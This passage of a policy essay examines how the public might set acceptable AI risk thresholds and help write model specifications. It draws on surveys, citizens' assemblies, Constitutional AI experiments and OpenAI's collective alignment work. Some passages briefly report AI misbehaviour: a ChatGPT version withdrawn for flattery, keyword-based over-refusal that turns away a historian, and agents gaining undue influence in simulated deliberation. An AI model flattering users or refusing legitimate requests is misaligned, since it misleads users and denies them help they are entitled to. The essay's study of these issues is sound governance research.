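The European Union has come close to the sequence they recommend. Its AI Act, passed in May 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice published on 10 July 2025 explained in more detail how to comply. The European Commission and the EU's AI Board assessed the code as adequate, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). Because the code appeared about fourteen months after the Act,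 a detailed clause written when the Act passed and fit for only nine months would have been out of date before anyone could use it.

The Act also contains one precise rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares this with the reporting threshold in an American executive order, which was ten times higher. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A developer can check such a number easily, even before training starts. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds centre on what people can measure, even where they cannot fully measure the risk, and recommends making thresholds easy to update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends that any threshold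 for compulsory audits be open to change.

In Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) took up the idea of principles-based duties and called for a regulator able to adapt its rules. Evidence from inside companies suggests that such duties should not stay general for long. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, concludes that staff are more likely to turn a requirement into lasting practice when it fits specific stages and decisions in their work. It also warns that companies can produce the required documents without changing much else. One way to meet both concerns would be to keep the aim broad but specify who must approve a release and on what evidence.

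Anthropic has moved its framework from rules towards principles, dropping fixed tests in 2024 and numbered safety levels for future models in 2026. Google DeepMind's conditions likewise depend on whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Schuett and colleagues favour broad wording at this stage, but only if regulators can correct a company's interpretation. An outside reviewer such as METR cannot do this. If no regulator intervenes, the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

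## Can the public set the level of acceptable risk?

In March 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had done well enough on cyberattack tests to pass the company's own early-warning threshold. Google had set the threshold, judged that the model had reached it and planned the response. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that a company should not make all of these decisions alone when everyone shares the danger. Governments don't let food and drug manufacturers be the only judges of whether their products are safe. Newman and colleagues would involve government, academia and civil society, which leaves open what ordinary citizens could usefully decide.

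### Two questions in one threshold

Suppose a rule forbids companies to release a model that adds more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a man-made pandemic. Choosing that limit means deciding how much danger people should bear, who should bear it and what they should get in return. Finding out whether a model exceeds the limit instead takes laboratory trials and statistics. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* says that experts can tell people what is possible and that public deliberation can show what is desirable.

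Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, applies this division to the jobs an assembly might be given. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it, because they can take their time and need no technical diagnosis. Working out what has gone wrong with an AI system suits them badly, because it takes speed and specialist knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could be dangerous. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on what they may do beforehand and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately.

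Xiyue's main example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned an existing long-term emissions target into policy proposals while weighing who should carry the burden. The example supports only part of the argument, because an assembly on AI risk would have to choose its own target.

People can choose a tolerable probability without knowing how to run the tests that measure it, but they need some technical facts.

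To set an acceptable level of risk, members of the public have to know what unit the probability applies to. One harmful answer in a million conversations sounds rare, but a service that handles a billion conversations a day would give a thousand harmful answers each day. People also need a rough idea of what they would give up for a lower risk. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk might insist on one in ten million if the extra safeguards delayed a model by a week, but not if they delayed a cancer treatment by ten years.

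The hardest problem is what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Claude Opus 4 got stricter safeguards because Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. Who should bear that burden is a question about values, even though it comes up during a technical assessment. An assembly that set an acceptable probability of harm but no rule for inconclusive tests would leave much of the decision to the testers.

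The two questions are separable, but an assembly can't just answer the first and leave the second to specialists. A better procedure would have the members propose a limit, hear from specialists what it would require and whether anyone could check it, and then confirm or change it. This takes longer than a single round of meetings, which is a problem if rules go out of date quickly.

### The number missing from developers' frameworks

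Developers have left plenty of room for the public to set the level of acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on consulting about how much risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10%, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI scored 0%. All twelve also scored 0% on justifying any departure from the levels of risk that other industries accept.

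The frameworks define how bad an outcome would be more clearly than how unlikely it must be. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also gives figures for casualties and damage, but neither company states what chance of such an event it would accept. As an example of a tolerance that includes both severity and probability, Stelling and colleagues give a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company's framework had a tolerance in that form.

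Governments have not set a number for acceptable risk either. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in how the UK regulates AI. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

### What people have been asked so far

The largest study of who should set thresholds mostly questioned experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to rate their agreement with 98 statements in September and October 2024, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Oxford University's AI governance initiative published the results with the OECD in a 2025 white paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

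The experts firmly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that included companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Support for public input averaged 0.66, the lowest of the six groups they considered. Support for input from AI companies was higher (1.12), even though the experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Some worried that the public, including those most affected, would lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason to keep citizens out of test design, but a weaker reason to keep them out of decisions about how much danger to accept.

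An open consultation ran alongside the survey from 26 July to 1 October 2024 and drew 45 people. The organisers promoted it by email and on LinkedIn. The participants were probably not typical members of the public. They recommended 79 publications and other resources, including 37 academic papers, and at least three had also taken the expert survey.

Neither exercise produced a number that a developer could apply. The experts did support setting a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower limit below which it needs no further reduction (0.91), and a duty to reduce risk between the two limits unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). They were neutral (0.00) on whether a breach of a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable.

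The survey also suggests that a public decision might meet resistance in the private sector. A risk threshold set by citizens would affect most release decisions only if developers derived their capability thresholds from it. Respondents outside the private sector tended to favour deriving them this way (0.70), but those in the private sector were about neutral (−0.08). Private-sector respondents made up only about a fifth of the sample, so this gap is only weak evidence.

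Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a much better sample of the public, but a different subject. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in a deliberative poll. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which helps to separate the effects of deliberation from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. The participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms whose predictions are used in decisions about, for instance, jobs, housing or health care. The law does not deal with generative AI. The exercise could inform legislators about consumer rights and companies' duties, but a frontier developer could not use it to set a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks. Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, reports that 503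 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in November 2025, a subject closer to the question of how models should behave.

The Swiss assembly came closer to addressing frontier risk. In the survey that preceded it, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 81% said the same about malicious uses such as hacking. But the forty members chose their own issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of content, and responsible practices. According to the EPFL AI Center, their twenty proposals included a federal AI office, help for people changing careers, labels for human-made work and action against cybercrime. The members also called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions autonomously. This was the closest they came to setting a threshold, but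 they didn't specify how much autonomy was too much.

It would be unfair to conclude from this that citizens can't set a threshold. The Swiss organisers never asked for one.

### A direct question about catastrophe

Researchers at the University of Queensland did ask the public directly, in a survey of 933 Australians. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to November 2025, and Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, set out the main results in January. Respondents did not deliberate, but they did face explicit trade-offs:

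- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay.
- Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by twenty years.

These answers show that people without technical training will say what they would give up for safety, but the answers are hard to turn into one rule. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, so a 1% risk of catastrophe is far above what nearly everyone said they expected. Yet only half refused that risk when the question offered large benefits in return. Some respondents may have thought the benefits were worth it, and others may not have noticed how far apart the two levels of risk were. An assembly could show its members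 both answers and ask them to explain the difference, which a survey can't easily do.

Noetel's headline figure also depends on how the risks are counted. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly five full airliners a day. The comparison treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as equal to a steady series of crashes with the same average number of deaths. Many people would consider the chance of disaster worse, since a society can recover from crashes. A mini-public would be well suited to judge whether the two are equally bad, and somebody has to decide that before the aviation standard can be meaningfully applied to AI.

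### From an accepted failure rate to a test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certification system that separates value judgments from measurement. First, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper limit on its true failure rate. The system passes only if that limit is no higher than δ.

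Levy and Perl insist that someone outside the company set δ, the acceptable level of risk, before testing. Otherwise a developer could look at its results and decide they were good enough. Levy and Perl call for structured public deliberation to choose δ, and compare this to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts a certain number of road deaths in return for mobility.

Suppose that after public deliberation a regulator sets δ at one in 1,000 for a car with automatic braking, so the camera system may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image in 1,000 under the agreed conditions. The regulator wants 99% confidence that the system meets this limit. If the true miss rate were one in 1,000, the chance of getting *n* independent images right would be 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 1% when *n* reaches 4,603. The developer therefore has to test the system on 4,603 randomly chosen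 images without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs about 6,600 images.

The 99% confidence level is also a choice. At 95% confidence, 2,995 images would be enough, but a system right at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing instead of 1%. Levy and Perl treat the confidence level as part of the technical stage, but citizens should discuss it along with δ because it determines how often the public is exposed to a system that should have failed.

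For their final calculation, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. To keep the error below *t* with a chance α of being wrong, the inequality requires

*n* = ln(1/α) / 2*t*<sup>2</sup>

If a system never fails in testing, *t* can be as large as δ. Hoeffding's inequality requires few assumptions and, as Levy and Perl acknowledge, is very conservative. The table compares it with the simpler calculation above, both at 99% confidence and with no failures.

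| Accepted failure rate (δ) | Images needed, simple calculation | Images needed, Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

The last row shows Levy and Perl's target for the braking system, which they borrow from aviation. The Hoeffding test would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. The aviation figure is a rate per hour, while the test measures failures per image, so somebody would have to convert one into the other.

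The method uses a shortcut to estimate the chance of rare failures. For each image, the software makes many small changes, such as adding glare, and records how confident the system is in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the software can estimate the chance of a failure even if none occurred in the tests. In one check on a language model, the estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. That is accurate enough for a δ of one in 100, but not for one in a billion, which is more than a million times smaller than the error.

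Levy and Perl's method has further problems with language models. When it makes random typing errors in a prompt, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee fails. The method also assumes that failures happen at random. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude deliberate attacks, such as a terrorist trying different requests until the model helps with a weapon. A developer could use the method for a camera, but can't yet use it to certify a frontier model against misuse.

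Their account of the public's role is thin as well. They leave the form of deliberation open, and the precedent they cite, aviation's one in a billion, came from decades of discussion among experts. In their braking example, the regulator and the developer adopt that figure without consulting anyone else. They also let the regulator divide δ between conditions according to how often each occurs. A system could then perform quite badly in rare conditions and still pass overall. This is unfair to people who often face those conditions, and citizens who had approved only the total would not have agreed to it.

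If an assembly demanded aviation's safety level for frontier AI without hearing what a test can establish, it would be writing a rule that no developer could show it had met. Strict enforcement would make the rule a ban, so members should adopt it only if they understand that and want a ban.

### Small probabilities and leading questions

Most people have little feel for the difference between a risk of one in 10,000 and one in a million. Their answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40–60%. The median among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered after more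 than two further years of AI progress. The questions were also worded differently, and the audience picked from ranges of percentages while the researchers wrote in their own figures. These results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

But that question asked people how likely a disaster was. Setting a risk threshold requires their view of how high the probability of disaster can be before the risk becomes unacceptable, and they can form that view without being good forecasters. Experts don't agree on the forecast. Noetel quotes estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 from experienced forecasters that range from 2% to 12%. Members of an assembly could compare the risk with familiar ones or choose between described outcomes instead of starting with a number, and specialists could work out what range of probabilities their choices imply.

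Framing is harder to deal with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. An organiser who opened an assembly with job losses might therefore get a different sense of priorities from one who opened with pandemics. However, the test measured what moves people to act, not what they would tolerate after discussion. To make bias easier to spot, organisers can present the same risk in several ways, let opposing experts check the briefing material and publish how answers changed. None of the exercises above tested whether these precautions make judgments about very small probabilities more consistent.

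Citizens could avoid judging small probabilities if they were asked to set red lines, which Schuett and colleagues define as abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. An example is "No AI system should copy itself without human approval." Most of the detailed work on red lines has also come from specialists. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a closed session in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries identified seven areas for red lines, including loss of control, weapons and the manipulation of children. Some participants suggested banning AI systems from updating their own weights in real time. But they also pointed out that AI already helps to improve AI, and that any limit on a continuous process will look arbitrary. Somebody must still decide where the activity forbidden by a red line begins.

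### Forty people and a worldwide risk

Even a random sample of forty people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on an evenly divided question. For the 202 Americans in the Stanford poll, it is about 7. Only 734 of the 7,000 people invited in Switzerland answered the questionnaire, so the Swiss sample was not fully random. University graduates made up 44% of respondents and 49% of those who volunteered for the assembly. The organisers' weighted lottery reduced the graduates' share to 37.5% in the assembly, but a lottery can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as an unusual interest in AI.

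The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could ease this problem by summarising contributions from far more people than can meet in a room. Landemore's August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes the idea furthest. It proposes that the big AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never be allowed to do. Online deliberation would follow, then national and global assemblies, and each stage could correct the results of the faster one before it.

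Landemore, a political theorist, concedes that a document based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, and that AI models may distort the views they summarise. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This argument works less well for a risk threshold, because people can spend a century improving a constitution, but a threshold that is too loose may allow harm before anyone corrects it. A provisional limit would be easier to defend if it were strict and later assemblies could relax it.

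Deliberating at a larger scale also does not address risks that cross borders. A model released in California can help someone make a weapon anywhere, so the Australians, Americans and Swiss who took part in these exercises could not consent on behalf of everyone exposed. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, September 2026) called for an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in 2026, wants to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Both are still proposals, and no mini-public appears to have decided a risk threshold or a red line for frontier models in 2026.

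A small sample is less of a problem if its answer isn't final. A mini-public could recommend a limit and give its reasons, a large survey could test whether the wider population finds the limit reasonable, and a legislature could adopt or reject it. Elected representatives would supply the mandate that forty people lack, and they would have to state openly what chance of disaster they were accepting.

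## Can the public write the specification a model is trained on?

Members of the public have had more influence over how AI models behave than over how much danger developers are allowed to create. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people what their models should do, and OpenAI has changed its Model Spec in response. A model specification is also the standing rule that benefits most from slow deliberation, because one document affects every reply a model gives.

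### From a text to a reply

A developer has to teach a model to follow a specification. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI. In the first, an AI model revises draft replies using extracts from the constitution, and the developer trains the model on the revised versions. In the second, the model produces pairs of replies to many prompts. Another AI model, the grader, picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developer then rewards the model for replies like the ones the grader picked.

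Once in use, the model has to handle requests that were not in the collection, and OpenAI accepts that no training can cover every situation. A model may also learn the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, if it learns to refuse bomb-making requests by reacting to the word "bomb", it may turn away a historian asking about a wartime bombing and help someone who asks how to make an "explosive device".

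Despite these weaknesses, a single specification can govern many decisions. Landemore reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. If each user received only one reply a month, and a clause mattered in one reply in a thousand, it would govern a million replies every month. A release threshold might govern four decisions before it goes out of date. Six months of deliberation is therefore easier to justify for a specification than for a threshold, at least for clauses that will still be suitable when the deliberation ends. A badly chosen clause would affect just as many people, which is another reason to take time choosing.

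### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether members of the public could supply the text for a model's specification (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in pilot runs had been confused and sent in off-topic suggestions.

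The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and the participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as keeping the model up to date with the news.

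Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. To score a statement, Huang and colleagues multiplied the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree with it by the same probability for the other group:

Score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

This protects the smaller group. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement. The larger group had nearly twice as many members, so about 72% of all participants would support the statement, but its score would be only 0.29. Huang and colleagues kept statements that scored at least 0.723. They chose this cut-off because it left 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. Matching the number made the two texts easier to compare, but it also meant that the length of the company's constitution limited how many ideas the public's could contain.

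The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The one trained on the public's text showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's text on harmlessness, equivalent to choosing it in about 53 of 100 comparisons.

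The models also handled controversial subjects differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the model with the public constitution seems to have declined questions of political opinion more often.

Landemore cites the experiment as evidence that public input can make a model better. The experiment supports this for social bias, although Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the difference as clear but small. It is weaker evidence that the model followed the public's principles, because the researchers had no direct way to measure that. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle in its constitution. Anthropic also thinks training both models on the same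 prompts was probably a mistake. For example, a principle about disabled users can't have much effect if few of the prompts involve disability.

The scoring method left another gap by excluding two statements that failed to win over both groups, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. This avoided imposing either group's view on the other. But users will still ask questions on which the two values conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

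### OpenAI's survey of particular replies

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of writing principles. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four possible replies to each. They ranked the replies, explained their choices, and rated or wrote criteria for a good reply.

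OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed edits. In the automated version, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and tested whether that wording brought the ranker closer to the participants' choices. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher picked up some points the automated method missed, including one about indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read everything if many more people took part.

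OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals and put off or rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the main outcomes.

| Subject | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified that the model may write it, whatever the topic | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Kept the restriction, although many participants wanted to loosen it | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
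| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed a change that participants supported | Need for more research and product development |

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. A participant who sees one request, perhaps for a message persuading a nurse to support a hospital tax, may find it harmless, but OpenAI also has to consider a campaign that sends a million such messages. Participants did not see this argument in the survey, so nobody knows whether it would have changed their minds. In a mini-public, OpenAI's staff could have presented the argument and the members could have questioned it. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged examples without weighing such trade-offs, and that it did not check the final proposals with them.

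Anthropic's participants could vote on one another's statements but not discuss them, and OpenAI's participants answered individually, so neither company's exercise was a mini-public.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the OpenAI survey, published about 15,000 of the criteria for 986 prompts. Many of these criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion told the model to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another told it to include the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also produced a short version with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt.

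They tested both versions on new replies, which 982 people ranked. Each version matched the crowd's overall ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. The short version is therefore a fair guide to the crowd's average preference but a poor guide to any individual's. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

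### Who wrote the documents in use in 2026

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported in February 2025 that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes to the spec. The larger survey followed that August. In March 2026, OpenAI also mentioned feedback forms and published criticism as sources of changes. Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the text, and anyone at the company can propose an edit.

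The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the higher a rule ranked, the less likely the company was to adopt a public proposal about it. Fixed safety boundaries rank highest, above defaults such as the model's tone. The public therefore has the least influence over the safety boundaries and the most over defaults, which users can already change for themselves.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from Claude's users. In 2025, Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Such interviews might help people who are drafting a constitution, but they don't let users propose or vote on its principles, as the 2023 experiment let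 participants do.

Researchers at OpenAI have written that choosing the values AI systems should embody requires deliberation across society. Consulting more people might still not satisfy Abiri (2026), who argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good procedures can make a company's rules less arbitrary without justifying its power to make them. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what people may post on the company's platforms. Abiri wants institutions that the public already recognises to help write and revise the rules, and wants people to get reasons they can understand and an impartial way to challenge decisions.

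If Abiri is right, a survey that a developer commissions and interprets is only advice. Advice may be enough for setting a chatbot's tone. It is harder to accept for a rule on political persuasion, because the developer is deciding what role a billion people's main AI tool may have in elections.

### A constitution that keeps disagreements

Beltoft and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark, propose that in countries that build their own AI models, citizens and a deliberative body keep revising the models' constitutions. Each provision would carry one of three labels. A "settled" provision has no serious opposition. A "contested" one includes a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supported each and why. An "underdetermined" one deliberately leaves the answer open until someone knows where and how the model will be used, for instance when different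 countries' laws conflict.

Beltoft and colleagues set three conditions for calling a question contested, so that people don't apply the label to every difficult question. The disagreement must survive informed discussion, it must belong to an identifiable group, not just individuals, and it must concern values, not facts. The two statements about liberty and the common good that Anthropic's experiment dropped might well have qualified. Both could then have stayed in the text for a later assembly to reconsider. A record of minority versions would also show whether the same group kept losing.

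But after a disagreement is recorded, someone still has to decide how the model should reply. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could present several views, use the main version by default or refer the matter to a person, and they leave the choice to those who train and deploy it. In a commercial product, that would usually be the developer.

They also tested the process in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people with good intentions held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. The simulation starts with such a committee, but a real government would have to find a way to form one. Regular reviews would still suit a fast-changing document better than a single assembly, since people could revise one section without starting again.

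### Can AI agents deliberate for people?

Another proposal would make public input much faster. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that argue on people's behalf. Each agent interviews the person it represents and then joins a discussion with other agents, while a separate AI model drafts a policy and revises it after each round. The agents could deal with technical subjects that would take people a long time to learn, and could consider confidential information that a developer can't share with the public. The process might be fast enough to finish before a developer has to make a decision.

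Anthis and colleagues asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget between AI safety priorities. On a ten-point scale, participants rated joining the discussion themselves 7.6 on average, sending an agent 6.9, and telling their views to a single AI model that decided alone 6.1. Sending an agent closed about half of the gap between the single model and direct participation on this scale, and 68% of the gap in satisfaction on a longer questionnaire. Participants rated sending an agent and taking part themselves as about equally fair.

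Even the people who took part themselves talked only to AI agents, so the experiment didn't compare agents with a human assembly. Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other people, and participants' answers were evenly split.

An agent's influence also depended on more than its arguments. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more effect on the result if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their demands in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude rather than on four other companies' models. Someone who knew this could get more say than a neighbour with the same opinions. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

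These agents are closer to predicting deliberation than to deliberating. People join a mini-public partly because they may change their minds when they hear from others. An agent with only a short interview to go on must guess how its person would respond to an argument the person has never heard. In an earlier test with simulated people, agents drafting written policies agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because budgets force the agents to choose between priorities.

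However, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after the agents' discussion, compared with 15.4 points after taking part directly. This suggests that people can learn from a debate between agents, although some might have given a different answer just because the researchers asked them twice. Most participants also thought their agent had represented them accurately. A stronger test would let people deliberate with one another and then check whether their agents had reached the same conclusions.

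Until agents pass such a test, developers could use them for urgent questions about detailed clauses, after a human assembly has settled the principles. The people represented should be able to read the discussion and overrule their agents. Anthis and colleagues likewise recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

### One text, different readings

No matter how the public contributes, somebody or something has to interpret the final text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must apply general language to cases its drafters did not foresee. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who gave two reasons this is hard. Lawmakers do not know all the facts that will arise, and they have not fully decided what they would want if they knew them.

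Two principles in OpenAI's Model Spec, "Do not lie" and "Be warm", show the difficulty because they can conflict. Suppose a user has spent three years writing a first novel with a weak opening and asks whether it is ready to send to literary agents. The model could call the book wonderful, say bluntly that it isn't ready, or praise what works and advise the user to rewrite the opening first. A grader that considered only warmth might choose the first reply, and one that considered only honesty would accept either of the others. OpenAI, which withdrew a version of ChatGPT in 2025 for being too flattering, addresses this conflict in its guidance. It tells the model to be polite but not to tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interest. That excludes the first reply and favours the third.

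Now suppose the user sent the novel off yesterday and asks only whether the model likes it. One grader might want the model to mention the weak opening, because the user may need to revise the book later. Another might want it to praise the best chapters truthfully and save the criticism until the user asks for it. Neither reply contains a lie, and both graders could say they had the user's interest in mind. The grader's preference would then shape how the model treats other anxious writers, even though the people who agreed on the two principles never considered the question.

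Training can also change the balance between principles while their wording stays the same. Early models in Anthropic's 2023 experiment responded to "hey" by apologising for their earlier harmful replies. The researchers found that too much of the training data concerned harmlessness, and they fixed the problem by giving those examples less weight. The public, which had voted on the principles, did not vote on this weighting.

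OpenAI's 80% figure gives only a rough idea of how far readings differ, because when a participant and the ranker disagreed, the participant may have disliked the rule or the ranker may have misread it. OpenAI says that the rankings can change with the model that produces them. For example, graders could apply the rule that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" in many ways. Staff who knew the intended meaning could not check hundreds of thousands of rankings, and OpenAI left the comparison of different graders to future research. Even if two graders disagreed about only 1% of replies, the choice of grader could affect ten million replies a month if a billion users each received one.

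Courts reduce this kind of uncertainty by following earlier decisions, and a specification can include decided cases too. OpenAI's specification has examples of good and bad replies, such as one showing that a model should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification. A mini-public could agree on principles and also decide a few dozen hard cases, giving its reasons. The developer could keep some of these cases out of training and use them to test each new grader. If the grader decided many of them differently from the mini-public, the developer would know before using it to train a model.

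## What happened when the public set rules for rationing medical care?

Members of the public have helped write rules for AI models only since 2023, so we can't yet see what happens to such rules over many years. Medicine has a longer record. In Britain, a panel of citizens advised the body that recommends treatments to the health service. Several years before COVID-19, Maryland residents discussed who should get a ventilator in a severe pandemic. In both places, specialists and officials turned the public's views into written rules for professionals to apply.

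### Britain's Citizens Council

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has advised Britain's National Health Service on treatments since 1999. It measures a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in poorer health. If a new drug costs £12,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds the equivalent of six months in full health, the extra cost is £24,000 for each QALY gained. From 2004, as Charlton explains in *NICE and Fair?* (2019), NICE's committees could normally call a treatment cost-effective only if this figure fell within or below a range of £20,000 to £30,000.

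The health service has a limited budget, so money for an expensive drug comes from other patients' care. But the cost range doesn't settle whether a QALY should count for more when the patient is a child or is close to death. NICE accepted that it had no particular legitimacy to decide such questions, and in 2002 it set up the Citizens Council to advise on them. More than 35,000 people enquired about the 30 places and 4,327 applied, according to the NICE Citizens Council's first report. A specialist company then used random selection and telephone interviews to assemble a cross-section of the population, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. All the members had volunteered, so the council was less random than a mini-public whose organisers invite people at random.

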